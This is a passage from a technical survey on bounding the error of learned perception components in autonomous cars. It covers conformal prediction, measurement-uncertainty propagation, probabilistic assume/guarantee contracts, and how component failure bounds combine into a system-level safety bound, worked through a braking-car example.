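Their proof takes any image x and any distance y, and alters the distribution of cases slightly so that a tiny fraction ε of them consists of x paired with y. Under the altered distribution, the distance for image x is almost certainly y, so a method that meets the guarantee must include y in its interval for x at least 95% of the time. But if ε is small enough, N calibration cases from the altered distribution almost certainly look just like N cases from the original one, so the method must include y under the original distribution too. Since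 y could be any distance, each distance must be in the interval at least 95% of the time, however implausible it is. If distance has no upper limit, the interval is infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

This holds even when nearby images have similar errors, because the method has to allow for cases where they don't. Engineers who assume some smoothness can do better, but they have to justify that assumption.

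A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage for every group that makes up at least a given share of inputs. If average coverage is 99.8%, then any group with a 4% share has at least 95% coverage, because even if all the misses (0.2% of inputs) fell in that group, they would affect only 0.2/4, or 5%, of it. Raising average coverage this high makes the intervals much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that guarantees coverage for all such groups can produce substantially narrower intervals.

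Engineers can avoid most of that drawback by defining the groups in advance. They calibrate separately on low-sun and ordinary images, and each group gets its own q and its own guarantee. To do this, they must first think of low sun and then collect enough low-sun images. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, found that a single bound for everyone gave too little coverage to groups with unusually large errors, while separate bounds gave too little to groups with few calibration patients. Later sections use separate bounds for different regions of the car's state and address bounds that must hold over time or after conditions change.

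Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, works out what average coverage implies for single inputs. For any δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives zero, so the average guarantees nothing about the worst 5% of inputs. Engineers who know how much coverage varies between inputs can get a somewhat stronger bound. A variance of 0.01, about what Colombo estimated on four standard datasets, would raise the 50% to 65%, which is still a weak premise for a proof about braking.

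### Bayesian posteriors and ensembles

Bayesian neural networks and ensembles are meant to indicate which images are hard, which neither Clopper-Pearson nor the simplest conformal score does. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on its parameters and, after training, gives a posterior (updated) distribution over distances for each image. For example, if the model and prior are right, the distance lies between 38 and 42 metres with 95% probability. Angelopoulos and Bates write that such predictors rely on many assumptions that are unverifiable or incorrect. A proof would have to include the model and prior as premises, and hardly anyone could defend a prior over millions of network weights.

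An ensemble of separately trained networks gives only the spread of their estimates, which is not a probability. If five networks put a vehicle at 39, 40, 40, 41 and 40 metres, the spread is small. But all five learned from the same images, so they may agree on the wrong distance for an object those images didn't include, such as an overturned lorry.

Conformal prediction can turn either estimate into a bound. Angelopoulos and Bates divide each calibration error by the network's uncertainty u(x), derive q from these ratios, and set the interval to the estimate ± q·u(x). If q is 2.4, an image with a spread u(x) of 0.5 metres gets ±1.2 metres, and a foggy one with a spread of 2 metres gets ±4.8 metres. The guarantee comes entirely from the calibration step and still holds only on average. A good ensemble makes the intervals narrower on easy images and wider on hard ones, so it should reduce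 the difference between low sun and ordinary light, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Propagating measurement uncertainty

Measurement science has an older method for instruments whose output follows from a known formula. The standard reference is the GUM, the guide in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which comes from a joint committee of international measurement bodies. For an output y = f(x₁, …, x_N) with independent inputs, its law of propagation is

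u_c²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ),

where u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of an input, in effect its standard deviation. Each derivative measures how strongly the output responds to that input.

A camera can estimate the distance to a vehicle without a neural network, as focal length × vehicle height / height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle height of 1.5 metres and a height in the image of 37.5 pixels, the distance is 40 metres. If the standard uncertainties in these inputs are 5 pixels, 5 centimetres and 1 pixel respectively, they contribute 0.2, 1.33 and 1.07 metres to the uncertainty in distance. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of these contributions, or 1.7 metres.

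This is only right if the input errors are independent. In JCGM's example, ten resistors calibrated against the same standard are connected in series. The formula for independent inputs gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance, but the correct figure is 1 ohm, because all ten share the standard's error. The same problem arises when the camera averages ten frames. Treating the frames as independent reduces the uncertainty from 1.7 metres to 0.54. But the errors in the assumed vehicle height and focal length are the same in every frame, and accounting for this gives an uncertainty of about 1.4 metres.

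To get an interval, engineers multiply the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor k. If the distribution is roughly normal and the uncertainty is based on enough data, k = 2 gives about 95% coverage and k = 3 about 99%. JCGM cautions that the level is "rather uncertain" in most cases, especially close to 100%, where safety thresholds lie. For a miss probability of 10⁻⁴, k must be 3.9 if the distribution is normal, which gives 6.7 metres here. If only the standard deviation is known and nothing is assumed about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality gives k = 100, or 172 metres.

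The propagation law is also a first-order approximation, which treats f as a straight line near the measured values. A supplement, ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), uses simulation instead, drawing inputs at random from their distributions and running each draw through the model. This avoids the straight-line approximation, but someone still has to supply the input distributions. The GUM suits lenses, radars and brake-pressure sensors, but it is little help with a network whose main fault is having learned the wrong function, because that error isn't among the inputs.

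### Judging an uncertainty measure by its effect on the system

All these methods describe the component on its own. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen et al., 2024) argues that an uncertainty measure has meaning only through how the rest of the system uses it. The paper models a system as a chain of modules, each of which passes on an output and possibly an uncertainty measure σ. The last module issues a control command u with cost C(u), and the system must satisfy P(C(u) > c) < α.

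Let z be the type of situation, such as whether another vehicle is near, and let l summarise how a module's uncertainty relates to its actual error. The law of total probability turns the requirement into

Σ_z Σ_l P(C(u) > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α.

The first factor describes how well the later modules cope with a given combination of uncertainty and error, and the second describes the module itself. If engineers know the first and third factors, they can use the inequality to determine which uncertainty measures are good enough.

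For the braking car, suppose that a wrong reading leads to a collision 20% of the time if the camera doesn't flag it, but only 1% of the time if the camera flags it as doubtful and the controller brakes early. Correct readings never cause a collision, and 2% of readings are wrong. If the camera flags none of the wrong readings, the risk is 0.02 × 20%, or 0.4%. If it flags nine out of ten of them, the risk falls to 0.058%, which meets a limit of 0.1% even though the camera's error rate is still 2%.

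Deglurkar and colleagues tested the idea on an autonomous driving system, with 12,452 cases from real driving data recorded in Boston and Singapore. One module predicts where the nearest vehicle will go, and a planner then chooses a path. They compared two uncertainty measures taken from the same predictor: how spread out its most likely forecast is, and how undecided it is between different forecasts. They fed each one to a planner that keeps further away from other vehicles when uncertainty is high. Costs are in hundredths, relative to a system that knew the other vehicle's future path, and lower is better:

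| Uncertainty measure given to the planner | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of the most likely forecast | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Indecision between forecasts | 2.90 | −2.63 |

The first measure improved overall driving and changed safety little, while the second gave the best safety but the worst overall driving. With a planner that falls back on staying in its lane, the same measures made overall driving better than in the system without uncertainty, but safety costs rose to about 8.

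Their other system warns pilots of vehicles on the runway. A detector gives each sighting a confidence score, and a tracker decides whether the object is real. A simple tracker that used each score as given had an average miss rate of 0.286, compared with 0.217 for a tracker that ignored the scores. A tracker that compared recent scores with past data reached 0.204, but with more false alarms (0.079 against 0.048). It also handled badly calibrated scores better than the simple tracker. When the team made the images brighter or darker, the tracker that ignored the scores kept its miss rate acceptable over the widest range of brightness.

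These experiments support the main claim, since the same measure changed with the planner, the tracker and the goal. They don't provide a guarantee, because Deglurkar and colleagues estimate the probabilities in the inequality by counting cases, with no confidence intervals. They call the resulting specification approximate. Engineers could replace each count with a Clopper-Pearson bound, but they would need plenty of data for every combination of l and z. The analysis also treats the system as open-loop, so it leaves out how a late braking decision changes the next image.

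### The methods compared

"Usable" in this table means usable as a premise in a proof that calculates with probabilities. Every method that relies on test data also assumes that the test cases resemble those the car will meet.

| Method | Statement obtained | Main assumption | Usable in a proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper-Pearson | With confidence c, the failure probability is at most p | Independent tests with one failure probability | Yes |
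| Intervals on a table of mistakes | With confidence c, every entry lies in its interval | The same, within each row | Yes, if the proof can handle ranges |
| Split conformal, standard rank | The error is within q with probability 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and inputs | Exchangeability | Not as a fact about one calibrated camera |
| Split conformal, higher rank | With confidence c, at least 1 − α of new errors are within q | Independent draws from one distribution | Yes, for a random input but not for a particular state |
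| Split conformal, higher rank in each group | The same, for each group | Groups fixed in advance, with enough data in each | Yes, group by group |
| Bayesian posterior | If the model and prior are right, the value lies in the interval with probability 1 − α | Correct model and prior | Only with the model and prior as premises |
| Ensemble spread | The networks differ by this much | None, but the spread is not a probability | No, unless calibrated |
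| GUM propagation | A standard uncertainty, or an interval with an approximate level | Known, nearly linear formula; known correlations; roughly normal output for the interval | Rarely, for very small probabilities |
| Inequality of Deglurkar and colleagues | The system meets its limit if the module's errors and uncertainty satisfy the inequality | True probabilities for the later modules and situations; open loop | The inequality yes, the counted estimates no |

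## Writing component requirements as probabilistic contracts

The camera's 2-metre error bound applies only in conditions like those of the tests, so a proof that uses the bound has to state those conditions too. A contract states both. Formally, it is a pair (A, G) of sets of runs, where a run is one complete trace of the car and its surroundings. A contains the runs in which the surroundings behave as the component needs, and G contains the runs in which the component does what its maker promises. If M is the set of runs that a component allows, the component satisfies the contract when

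M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A component M satisfies a contract if every run of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) and *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) both start from this definition and then add probability.

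Suppose the camera's contract assumes clear weather (A) and guarantees that every estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance (G). Replacing the guarantee with "either the weather is not clear or every estimate is within 2 metres", written G ∪ ¬A, does not change which cameras satisfy the contract. The formulas below use this version, called the canonical form.

Composition describes two components working together:

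C₁ ∥ C₂ has guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The second half of the assumption is needed because one component may supply what the other needs. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the estimate is below 50 metres. Its contract assumes estimates within 2 metres of the truth and guarantees braking whenever the true distance is below 48 metres. When an analyst composes this with the camera's contract, the result no longer has to assume accurate estimates, because the camera guarantees them in clear weather. The composed assumption covers only clear-weather runs and some runs that the two guarantees rule out anyway. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if M₁ satisfies C₁ and M₂ satisfies C₂, together they satisfy C₁ ∥ C₂.

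Conjunction combines two requirements on the same component as (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂). If one contract limits errors to 2 metres by day and another limits them to 5 metres at night, their conjunction covers both day and night, each with its own limit.

Refinement determines when one contract can replace another. C refines C′ if

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′,

so C assumes no more and guarantees no less. A camera contract that also covers light rain and promises errors within 1 metre refines the original one. Refinement carries over to composition, so the camera's supplier and the brakes' supplier can each improve their part without consulting the other. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, have put a contract theory of this kind through a mechanical proof check.

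### When a failed assumption counts as success

So far a contract has to hold in every run. The obvious way to add probability is to require it in most runs. In the theory of Delahaye and Caillaud, a component satisfies a contract with level β if at most a fraction 1 − β of runs meet the assumption and break the guarantee. That is the probability of an implication:

P(A implies G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G | A)).

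The level at which a component satisfies its contract can be very misleading, because the contract also holds whenever its assumption fails. Suppose a contract for brakes assumes that the controller orders full braking and guarantees that the car then decelerates at 8 m/s². If the controller orders full braking in 1% of drives and the brakes never work, the contract still holds in the other 99%, where the assumption fails. The brakes satisfy their contract with level 99%, but P(G | A), the probability that they work when needed, is zero.

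The 99% correctly gives the share of drives without a brake failure, and an analyst can use it to estimate risk per drive in the same traffic. It does not measure the reliability of the brakes, because it also depends on how often the controller orders full braking. In a city where the controller does so in 20% of drives, this share is 80% for the same brakes.

Rearranging the formula shows how high β must be to guarantee a useful conditional probability. If the assumption holds in 1% of drives and the brakes should work 99.9% of the time when needed, β has to be at least 99.999%. The analyst also has to know how often the assumption holds, which depends on traffic and which a brake supplier may not know.

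The conditional probability is itself an average over all the runs that meet the assumption. Hampus and Nyberg (2024), in *Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications*, use a stricter definition, under which the bound must hold for every input that meets the assumption. The earlier low-sun example (98% coverage in ordinary light, 25% in the 4% of images with low sun) shows how far apart the definitions can be. Suppose those figures describe clear weather, which occurs in 90% of runs, with one reading per run:

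| Meaning of "the interval is right in clear weather" | Highest probability the contract can state |
| --- | --- |
| Implication, over all runs | 95.6% |
| Conditional on clear weather | 95.1% |
| In every kind of light | 25% |

All three would look the same on a supplier's data sheet.

### Where each theory puts the probability

Delahaye and Caillaud model randomness as part of the environment. Their contract lists the random inputs and gives a distribution over the histories of those inputs. The other inputs may take any value, and the component is judged on the worst case. Their main theorem is that if M₁ satisfies C₁ with level β₁ and M₂ satisfies C₂ with level β₂, the two together satisfy C₁ ∥ C₂ with level β₁β₂. For example, a camera with level 99.9% and brakes with level 99.95% have a combined level of 99.85%.

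The multiplication is valid because their definition of composition requires the two contracts to have separate random inputs and treats those inputs as independent. Snow affects both the camera and the brakes. If weather is a random input to both contracts, the theorem doesn't apply. (The union bound also gives 99.85% here and needs no independence, so the theorem gains almost nothing in this case.)

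Distance causes a less obvious problem because it is an input to the camera that the brakes help determine, and in this theory another component can't control a random input. Delahaye and Caillaud address this with a "wrapper", which takes the value from either the distribution or the other component without specifying which, so the analyst has to allow for both.

They also define a graded refinement, in which γ measures how much of one contract's guarantee lies inside another's. If a component satisfies the first contract at level β, they derive a level of βγ for the second. This is useful when engineers discover a type of failure that the original contract assumed would not happen. But γ has to describe the component's own runs. A camera whose error is always 1.5 metres will always meet a 2-metre guarantee and never meet a 1-metre one, however much the two guarantees overlap. *Probabilistic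 contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) extends the theory from reliability to availability, and reduces checking satisfaction and refinement to standard verification problems.

*Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2010) includes probabilities in the model of the component itself. The model is an Interactive Markov Chain, a diagram of states in which some steps are actions and others are random. A contract is a similar diagram with an interval in place of each probability. A contract for the brakes could require that, after an order for full braking, they respond with probability between 0.99 and 1. An action that breaks the assumption leads to a special state from which the component may do anything. Because the interval applies from the moment of the order, brakes that never work violate this contract, however rarely the controller uses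 them.

Gössler and colleagues prove "independent implementability", which means that if M satisfies C₁ and N satisfies C₂, then M and N running together satisfy C₁ ∥ C₂. When two random steps happen together, composition multiplies the endpoints of their probability intervals, so [0.99, 1] and [0.9, 1] become [0.891, 1]. Conjunction is harder with probabilities than without them. They show that a component can satisfy the conjunction of a contract with itself but not the contract. They therefore restrict conjunction to contracts in which the possible outcomes of each random step are clearly distinct.

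In one worked example, a computer must succeed with probability 0.999 and may try each calculation twice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, both fail with probability (1 − p)², so a processor with p = 0.969 is good enough. This relies on the contract's assumption that successive failures are independent, which would be false for a camera taking two pictures into the same low sun. An engineer could add separate states for low sun, but this would make the model larger.

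In the framework of Li and colleagues, a component either satisfies a contract or doesn't, and the probabilities appear inside the assumption and the guarantee. They write both in Stochastic Signal Temporal Logic, whose basic statements are chance constraints of the form

P(μ(v) ≤ 0) ≥ p,

where v is a random quantity and μ is a function of it. The car's guarantee could be that, at every step of an encounter, the gap is at least 5 metres with probability at least 0.999. If the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, this means that its average must be at least 8.1 metres.

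Because "at every step" is outside the probability, each of the five steps may have its own 0.1% of violations, and up to 0.5% of encounters could break the rule at some point. A safety threshold usually applies to the whole encounter, and the logic cannot directly express such a threshold.

In return, engineers can automate the checks. For linear systems with random noise, Li and colleagues translate the checks into mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are zeros and ones that record which parts of a formula are true. Many chance constraints have no exact formula, so the method uses a stricter and a looser approximation. If the stricter problem has a solution, some component could satisfy the contract. If even the looser problem has no solution, no component could. If only the looser problem has one, the check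 is inconclusive. The method suits the car's gap and speed because they change almost linearly. The camera's network is outside this class of systems, so an analyst would have to represent it as noise added to the true distance.

In Hampus and Nyberg's theory, a component takes an input trace in continuous time and returns a probability measure over output traces, so the time to failure can follow any distribution. To check that component contracts imply a system requirement, their algorithm lists the possible paths through all the contracts and treats each path's probability as an unknown. It then writes each contract, and the negation of the system requirement, as a linear inequality. They prove that if these inequalities have no solution, any system built from components that meet their contracts also meets the system requirement.

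Their example is a power supply with a backup. Main power fails within 6 hours with probability at most 30%. If it fails at 3 hours or later, the backup takes over for at least 2 hours with probability at least 80%. The system must supply power for 7 hours with probability above 45%. In the worst case, 30% of runs lose main power in the first 5 hours, too early for 2 hours of backup to last until hour 7, and the rest lose it between 6 and 7 hours. The backup then carries 80% of the remaining 70% to 7 hours, which is 56% of all runs.

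The inequalities give a lower figure because they apply the 80% only as an average over all failures after 3 hours. They also allow a backup that always works between 3 and 5 hours, when it doesn't help, and fails more often later, which lowers the worst case to 50%. The 45% requirement passes either way, but with a 55% requirement the algorithm would return "unknown" even though the correct answer is yes.

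This theory also excludes cycles, so no component's output can feed back into its own input. The braking car contains such a cycle because braking changes the next image. Hampus and Nyberg extended the theory to continuous state spaces, with a check that always terminates. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* presents their more general framework, which adds rules of deduction and uses emergency braking as its example. In a master's thesis at the truck maker Scania, Arnholm Söderberg (2024) wrote contracts of this kind for an autonomous vehicle's redundant brakes.

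### Deriving the camera's contract from the control proof

All these theories assume that someone has already written the contract, which is a large gap for learned components. The field is still working towards such contracts, as the title of Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues' *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) suggests. Nobody has a formal definition of which images show a vehicle at 40 metres, so nobody can prove that a network recognises them. The 2 metres in the camera's contract was also a guess, and the car might need better accuracy or manage with much worse.

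*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) derives the requirement on perception from the control proof. It first proves the system safe with perfect perception, using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The perception contract is then a set of pairs of true state and estimate for which acting on the estimate preserves the invariant.

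The calculation is short for the braking car. At 20 metres per second the car needs 30 metres to stop, so a suitable invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance by more than 5 metres. Leaving the brakes off for one half-second uses up 10 metres. At gaps above 45 metres, the car can therefore afford to miss one decision, and any estimate is acceptable. Between 35 and 45 metres it must brake at once. If the controller brakes whenever the estimate is below 50 metres, the contract at this speed is:

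| True gap | Acceptable estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Above 45 m | Any |
| 45 m | Below 50 m (up to 5 m too high) |
| 40 m | Below 50 m (up to 10 m too high) |
| 36 m | Below 50 m (up to 14 m too high) |

A uniform 2-metre limit would have been stricter than necessary everywhere. The limit also depends on speed. At 16 metres per second the car needs only 20 metres to stop, so at a gap of 40 metres any estimate would be acceptable. Underestimates never violate this contract, but frequent unnecessary braking would annoy passengers and endanger the driver behind.

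Real systems need software to find the contract. Astorga and colleagues use a decision-tree learner to generate a logical formula that covers all the errors in a set of labelled images. A verification engine checks whether the formula preserves the invariant and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. They applied this method to a lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues fit the network's typical output by regression, then analyse the controller's code to find the largest set of estimates around that output for which the system stays safe.

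Where engineers draw a component's boundary affects how simple its contract can be. In *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) calculates that a common type of network could receive about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ different images. A contract between the lens and the network would have to refer to those images. If the lens and the network form one component, the contract instead relates a true position to an estimated one, each of which is a few numbers.

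The proof still assumes that the real camera satisfies the contract, and engineers can only test this assumption. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still treats it as something to validate from data, because the network's dependence on its environment is too complex for a proof. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) estimates how often the perception system of an automated landing system satisfies its contract. It samples states and environments from a chosen distribution, using enough samples to bound the estimate's error at a stated confidence.

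Hsieh and colleagues report that in some parts of the state space, with probability at least 0.9, the network's output fell within the safe set more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the system is safe there because the model probably covers everything the network does. This conclusion seems too strong for a figure of 90%. Their safety proof assumes that the model includes every output of the network, so the proof applies only to runs in which every reading satisfies the contract. If each of the car's five braking decisions has a 10% chance of violating the contract, the union bound guarantees only that at least half of all encounters are free of violations.

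Partial conformance is still useful. Until the first violation the invariant holds, so

P(invariant fails during an encounter) ≤ P(at least one reading breaks the contract).

The earlier limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per braking decision can therefore apply to contract violations instead of all bad readings. About 15,000 test images without a violation would support this limit with 95% confidence, provided the images follow the distribution the car meets during encounters.

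Engineers can also check the contract on the road, if they have extra sensors that measure the true distance. Astorga and colleagues point out that this reveals more than watching for accidents. An error that does no harm on a dry road at low speed might still break the contract, because it would have been dangerous at other speeds or on a wet road.

A contract can also run in reverse, from the estimate to the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn to map each estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability, so the controller can act on the whole set instead of a single number. In their experiments, a quadcopter landed safely with this method and failed to without it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the invariant with a Lyapunov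 function, a quantity that falls as the system approaches its target. They use it to find the environmental conditions, such as lighting, in which a landing system stays stable.

### Using a contract in a different car

Suppose a supplier has shown that its camera meets the guarantee in 95% of cases, and another manufacturer wants to buy it. In Delahaye and Caillaud's theory, the contract includes the distribution of inputs, so the customer specifies that distribution and the supplier reports how often the camera meets the guarantee under it. This rate depends on both the camera and the distribution.

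The error rate of a camera with a learned perception network depends on which images the network receives, so almost all of the randomness in its errors comes from the environment. With brakes, some of the randomness comes from the part itself, through random flaws in the metal, although heat and wear also affect how often they fail.

If low sun makes up 12% of images in the new market instead of 4%, the camera's interval is right in 89% of images instead of 95%, even though the camera hasn't changed. Delahaye and Caillaud's refinement rule would prevent this mistake, because it applies only if both contracts give the shared random inputs the same distribution. A purchasing department that sees only the 95% figure could still make it.

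A better contract gives one probability for ordinary light and another for low sun, so the buyer can weight them by how often its own cars drive in each. This works only if low sun in the new market resembles low sun in the tests. Separate probabilities also help when the new car has a different controller. A car that follows more closely encounters more vehicles at short range, so an error rate for each distance is easier to transfer than one pooled rate.

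A perception contract is harder to transfer, because even the definition of an acceptable error depends on the rest of the car. If the new car's brakes slowed it by only 6 metres per second every second, it would need 38.5 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and would have to start braking at a gap of 53.5 metres. A controller that waits for an estimate below 50 metres before braking would be unsafe even with a perfect camera. The engineers would have to change the controller and derive a new contract, and the old pass rate would not apply to it. If they had kept the individual errors with their true distances and speeds, they could check the old images against the new contract.

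## Combining component bounds into a system bound

Once every component has a contract and a bound on how often it breaks that contract, an analyst has to combine the bounds into a single bound for the car. How to combine them depends on how the components are arranged and on what the analyst knows about whether they fail together.

### Components that must all work

Suppose the camera, the controller's computer and the brakes each fail in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, and the car collides only if at least one of them fails. If the failures are independent, all three work with probability at least 0.999³, so the risk is at most

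1 − (1 − 0.001)³ = 0.002997.

An analyst who doesn't know how component failures depend on each other can still use the union bound, P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B). It follows from the identity P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because dropping the last term can only raise the result. For three components that each fail with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.003. The true risk equals this bound if the failures never coincide, and falls to 0.001 if they always do.

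Assuming independence therefore lowers the bound by only 3 in a million here, so proving it is not worth the money. The union bound becomes loose when many components fail together. If 100 components all fail in the same 1 encounter in 1,000, the risk is 0.001 but the union bound gives 0.1.

### Components that back each other up

Now suppose the car has a camera and a radar, either of which can trigger braking, and each misses the obstacle in 1 encounter in 10,000. The car fails to brake only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability 10⁻⁸. If the analyst does not know how the misses are related, the best upper bound is 10⁻⁴, the same as for one sensor, because both sensors might miss the obstacle in the same encounters.

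The limits for both arrangements are called Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(p₁, p₂) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂)

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

For any p₁ and p₂, some form of dependence reaches each limit, so an analyst who knows only these two numbers can't tighten the limits. If p₁ and p₂ are upper bounds rather than exact values, as they usually are after testing, only the upper limits still hold.

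| Arrangement | Lowest possible | Independent | 1% common-cause failures | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three components at 0.001, all needed | 0.001 | 0.002997 | 0.00298 | 0.003 |
| Two sensors at 10⁻⁴, one is enough | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

Wrongly assuming independence barely changes the first row, but in the second it can understate the risk by a factor of 10,000.

### Partly known dependence

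A common-cause failure is one in which a single event disables several components. The usual simple model says that a fixed share β of each sensor's failures come from causes that disable both, and that the rest are independent. The probability of a joint failure is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1%, this gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so halving each sensor's failure rate halves the joint risk. If the sensors were independent, the same change would cut the joint risk to a quarter.

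A shared cause can make joint failure much more likely even if it disables each sensor only occasionally. Suppose it snows in 1% of encounters, each sensor misses the obstacle 1% of the time in snow and once in a million encounters otherwise, and the misses are independent given the weather. Each sensor's overall failure rate is about 10⁻⁴. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01², or 10⁻⁶, plus a negligible amount from clear weather, which is again about 100 times the product of the overall rates. The analyst can multiply the failure rates within each kind of weather and then average the results, weighted by how often each kind occurs, but must first identify every shared condition.

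When errors are distances instead of yes-or-no failures, an analyst can describe their dependence with a copula. This is a function C that joins two separate distributions F and G into a joint one:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

The choice of copula matters most for extreme errors, where data are scarcest. Suppose two sensors each exceed their error limits once in 10,000 encounters, with a correlation parameter of 0.5. Under a Gaussian copula, which has the dependence pattern of a joint normal distribution, the probability that both exceed their limits together is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Under a Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes extremes more likely to coincide, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A few thousand ordinary readings could not reliably show which copula describes errors this rare.

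A probability box is a pair of curves between which the true cumulative distribution must lie, so the analyst need not choose a single distribution. Suppose the camera's overestimate and the brakes' extra stopping distance must together stay within a 5-metre margin. If their total exceeds 5 metres, either the overestimate exceeds 3 metres or the extra stopping distance exceeds 2. If those events have probabilities of at most 0.001 and 0.0001, the total exceeds the margin with probability at most 0.0011. The analyst can try other splits, such as 4 metres and 1, and keep the lowest bound. The bound holds however the two errors depend on each other, but for that reason adding redundant components lowers it only a little.

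### Combining the confidences

Each component bound also has a chance of being wrong, and the analyst combines those chances separately. If one bound is correct with confidence c₁ and another with confidence c₂, then both are correct with confidence

- c₁c₂, if the two pieces of evidence are independent;
- c₁ + c₂ − 1, whatever the dependence.

The second rule uses the union bound, so the probability that at least one component bound is wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong. For two bounds at 99.9% confidence, the first rule gives 99.8001% and the second gives 99.8%. The difference grows when confidence is low and there are many bounds. Ten bounds at 95% give about 60% if the evidence is independent and 50% otherwise.

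Two bounds estimated from the same 1,000 drives can err together even if the components fail independently. Vin and colleagues use the product rule, but their tool can count a single simulation run as a test of every contract. An analyst who combines two bounds from the same runs should use c₁ + c₂ − 1 as the joint confidence, which is only slightly lower than the product when c₁ and c₂ are both 99.9%. The two case studies by Vin and colleagues don't have this problem, because each version of the argument tests only one contract.

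### Do separate sensor systems multiply reliability?

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, based a testing strategy on redundancy. Its paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents caused by sensing mistakes. Checking that rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. The paper proposes three subsystems, based on different technologies, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

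The calculation does not require full independence. It assumes that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

P(A and B) ≤ c · P(A) · P(B).

The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs of subsystems, so if each subsystem's error probability is at most p, the union bound limits the probability of a miss to 3cp². False alarms have the same bound, which brings the total to 6cp². With c = 1, meeting the target requires p to be at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 230,000 error-free hours per subsystem, which agrees with the paper's estimate that on the order of 10⁵ examples are needed instead of 10⁹.

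Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, made a simpler version of the argument for Intel, then Mobileye's owner. One channel uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. If each channel goes 10⁴ hours between dangerous failures, Weast multiplies the figures to get 10⁸ hours for the pair, ten times the goal of 10⁷. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate 10⁴ hours per channel in a few months. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's own human figure of 50,000 hours between injury accidents makes it 2,000 times.)

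Even if the channels are independent, the multiplication has a problem with units, because a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour becomes a probability only over a specified time window. If each channel fails at rate λ and each failure lasts for a time τ, then when one channel fails, the other is already down with probability λτ. Either channel can be the second to fail, so joint failures occur at a rate of about 2λ²τ. Weast's figure of 10⁸ hours is right if each failure lasts half an hour. The figure rises to about 4 × 10¹¹ hours for half-second lapses and falls to 500,000 hours for a calibration fault that lasts 100 hours.

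Common causes are more serious. If 1% of each channel's failures also disable the other channel, joint failures occur about once in 10⁶ hours, and the pair misses Weast's goal by a factor of ten. The pair meets the goal only if that share is at most about 0.1%.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* defends its assumption with an argument from physics. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which rarely affect a camera. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. These differences are a good reason to expect less correlation than between two cameras. However, the argument includes no measurement of c, and sensors share more than the weather.

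*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independence as a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental effects, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring. But it also describes software faults that can freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that can shift the sensors' data relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy.

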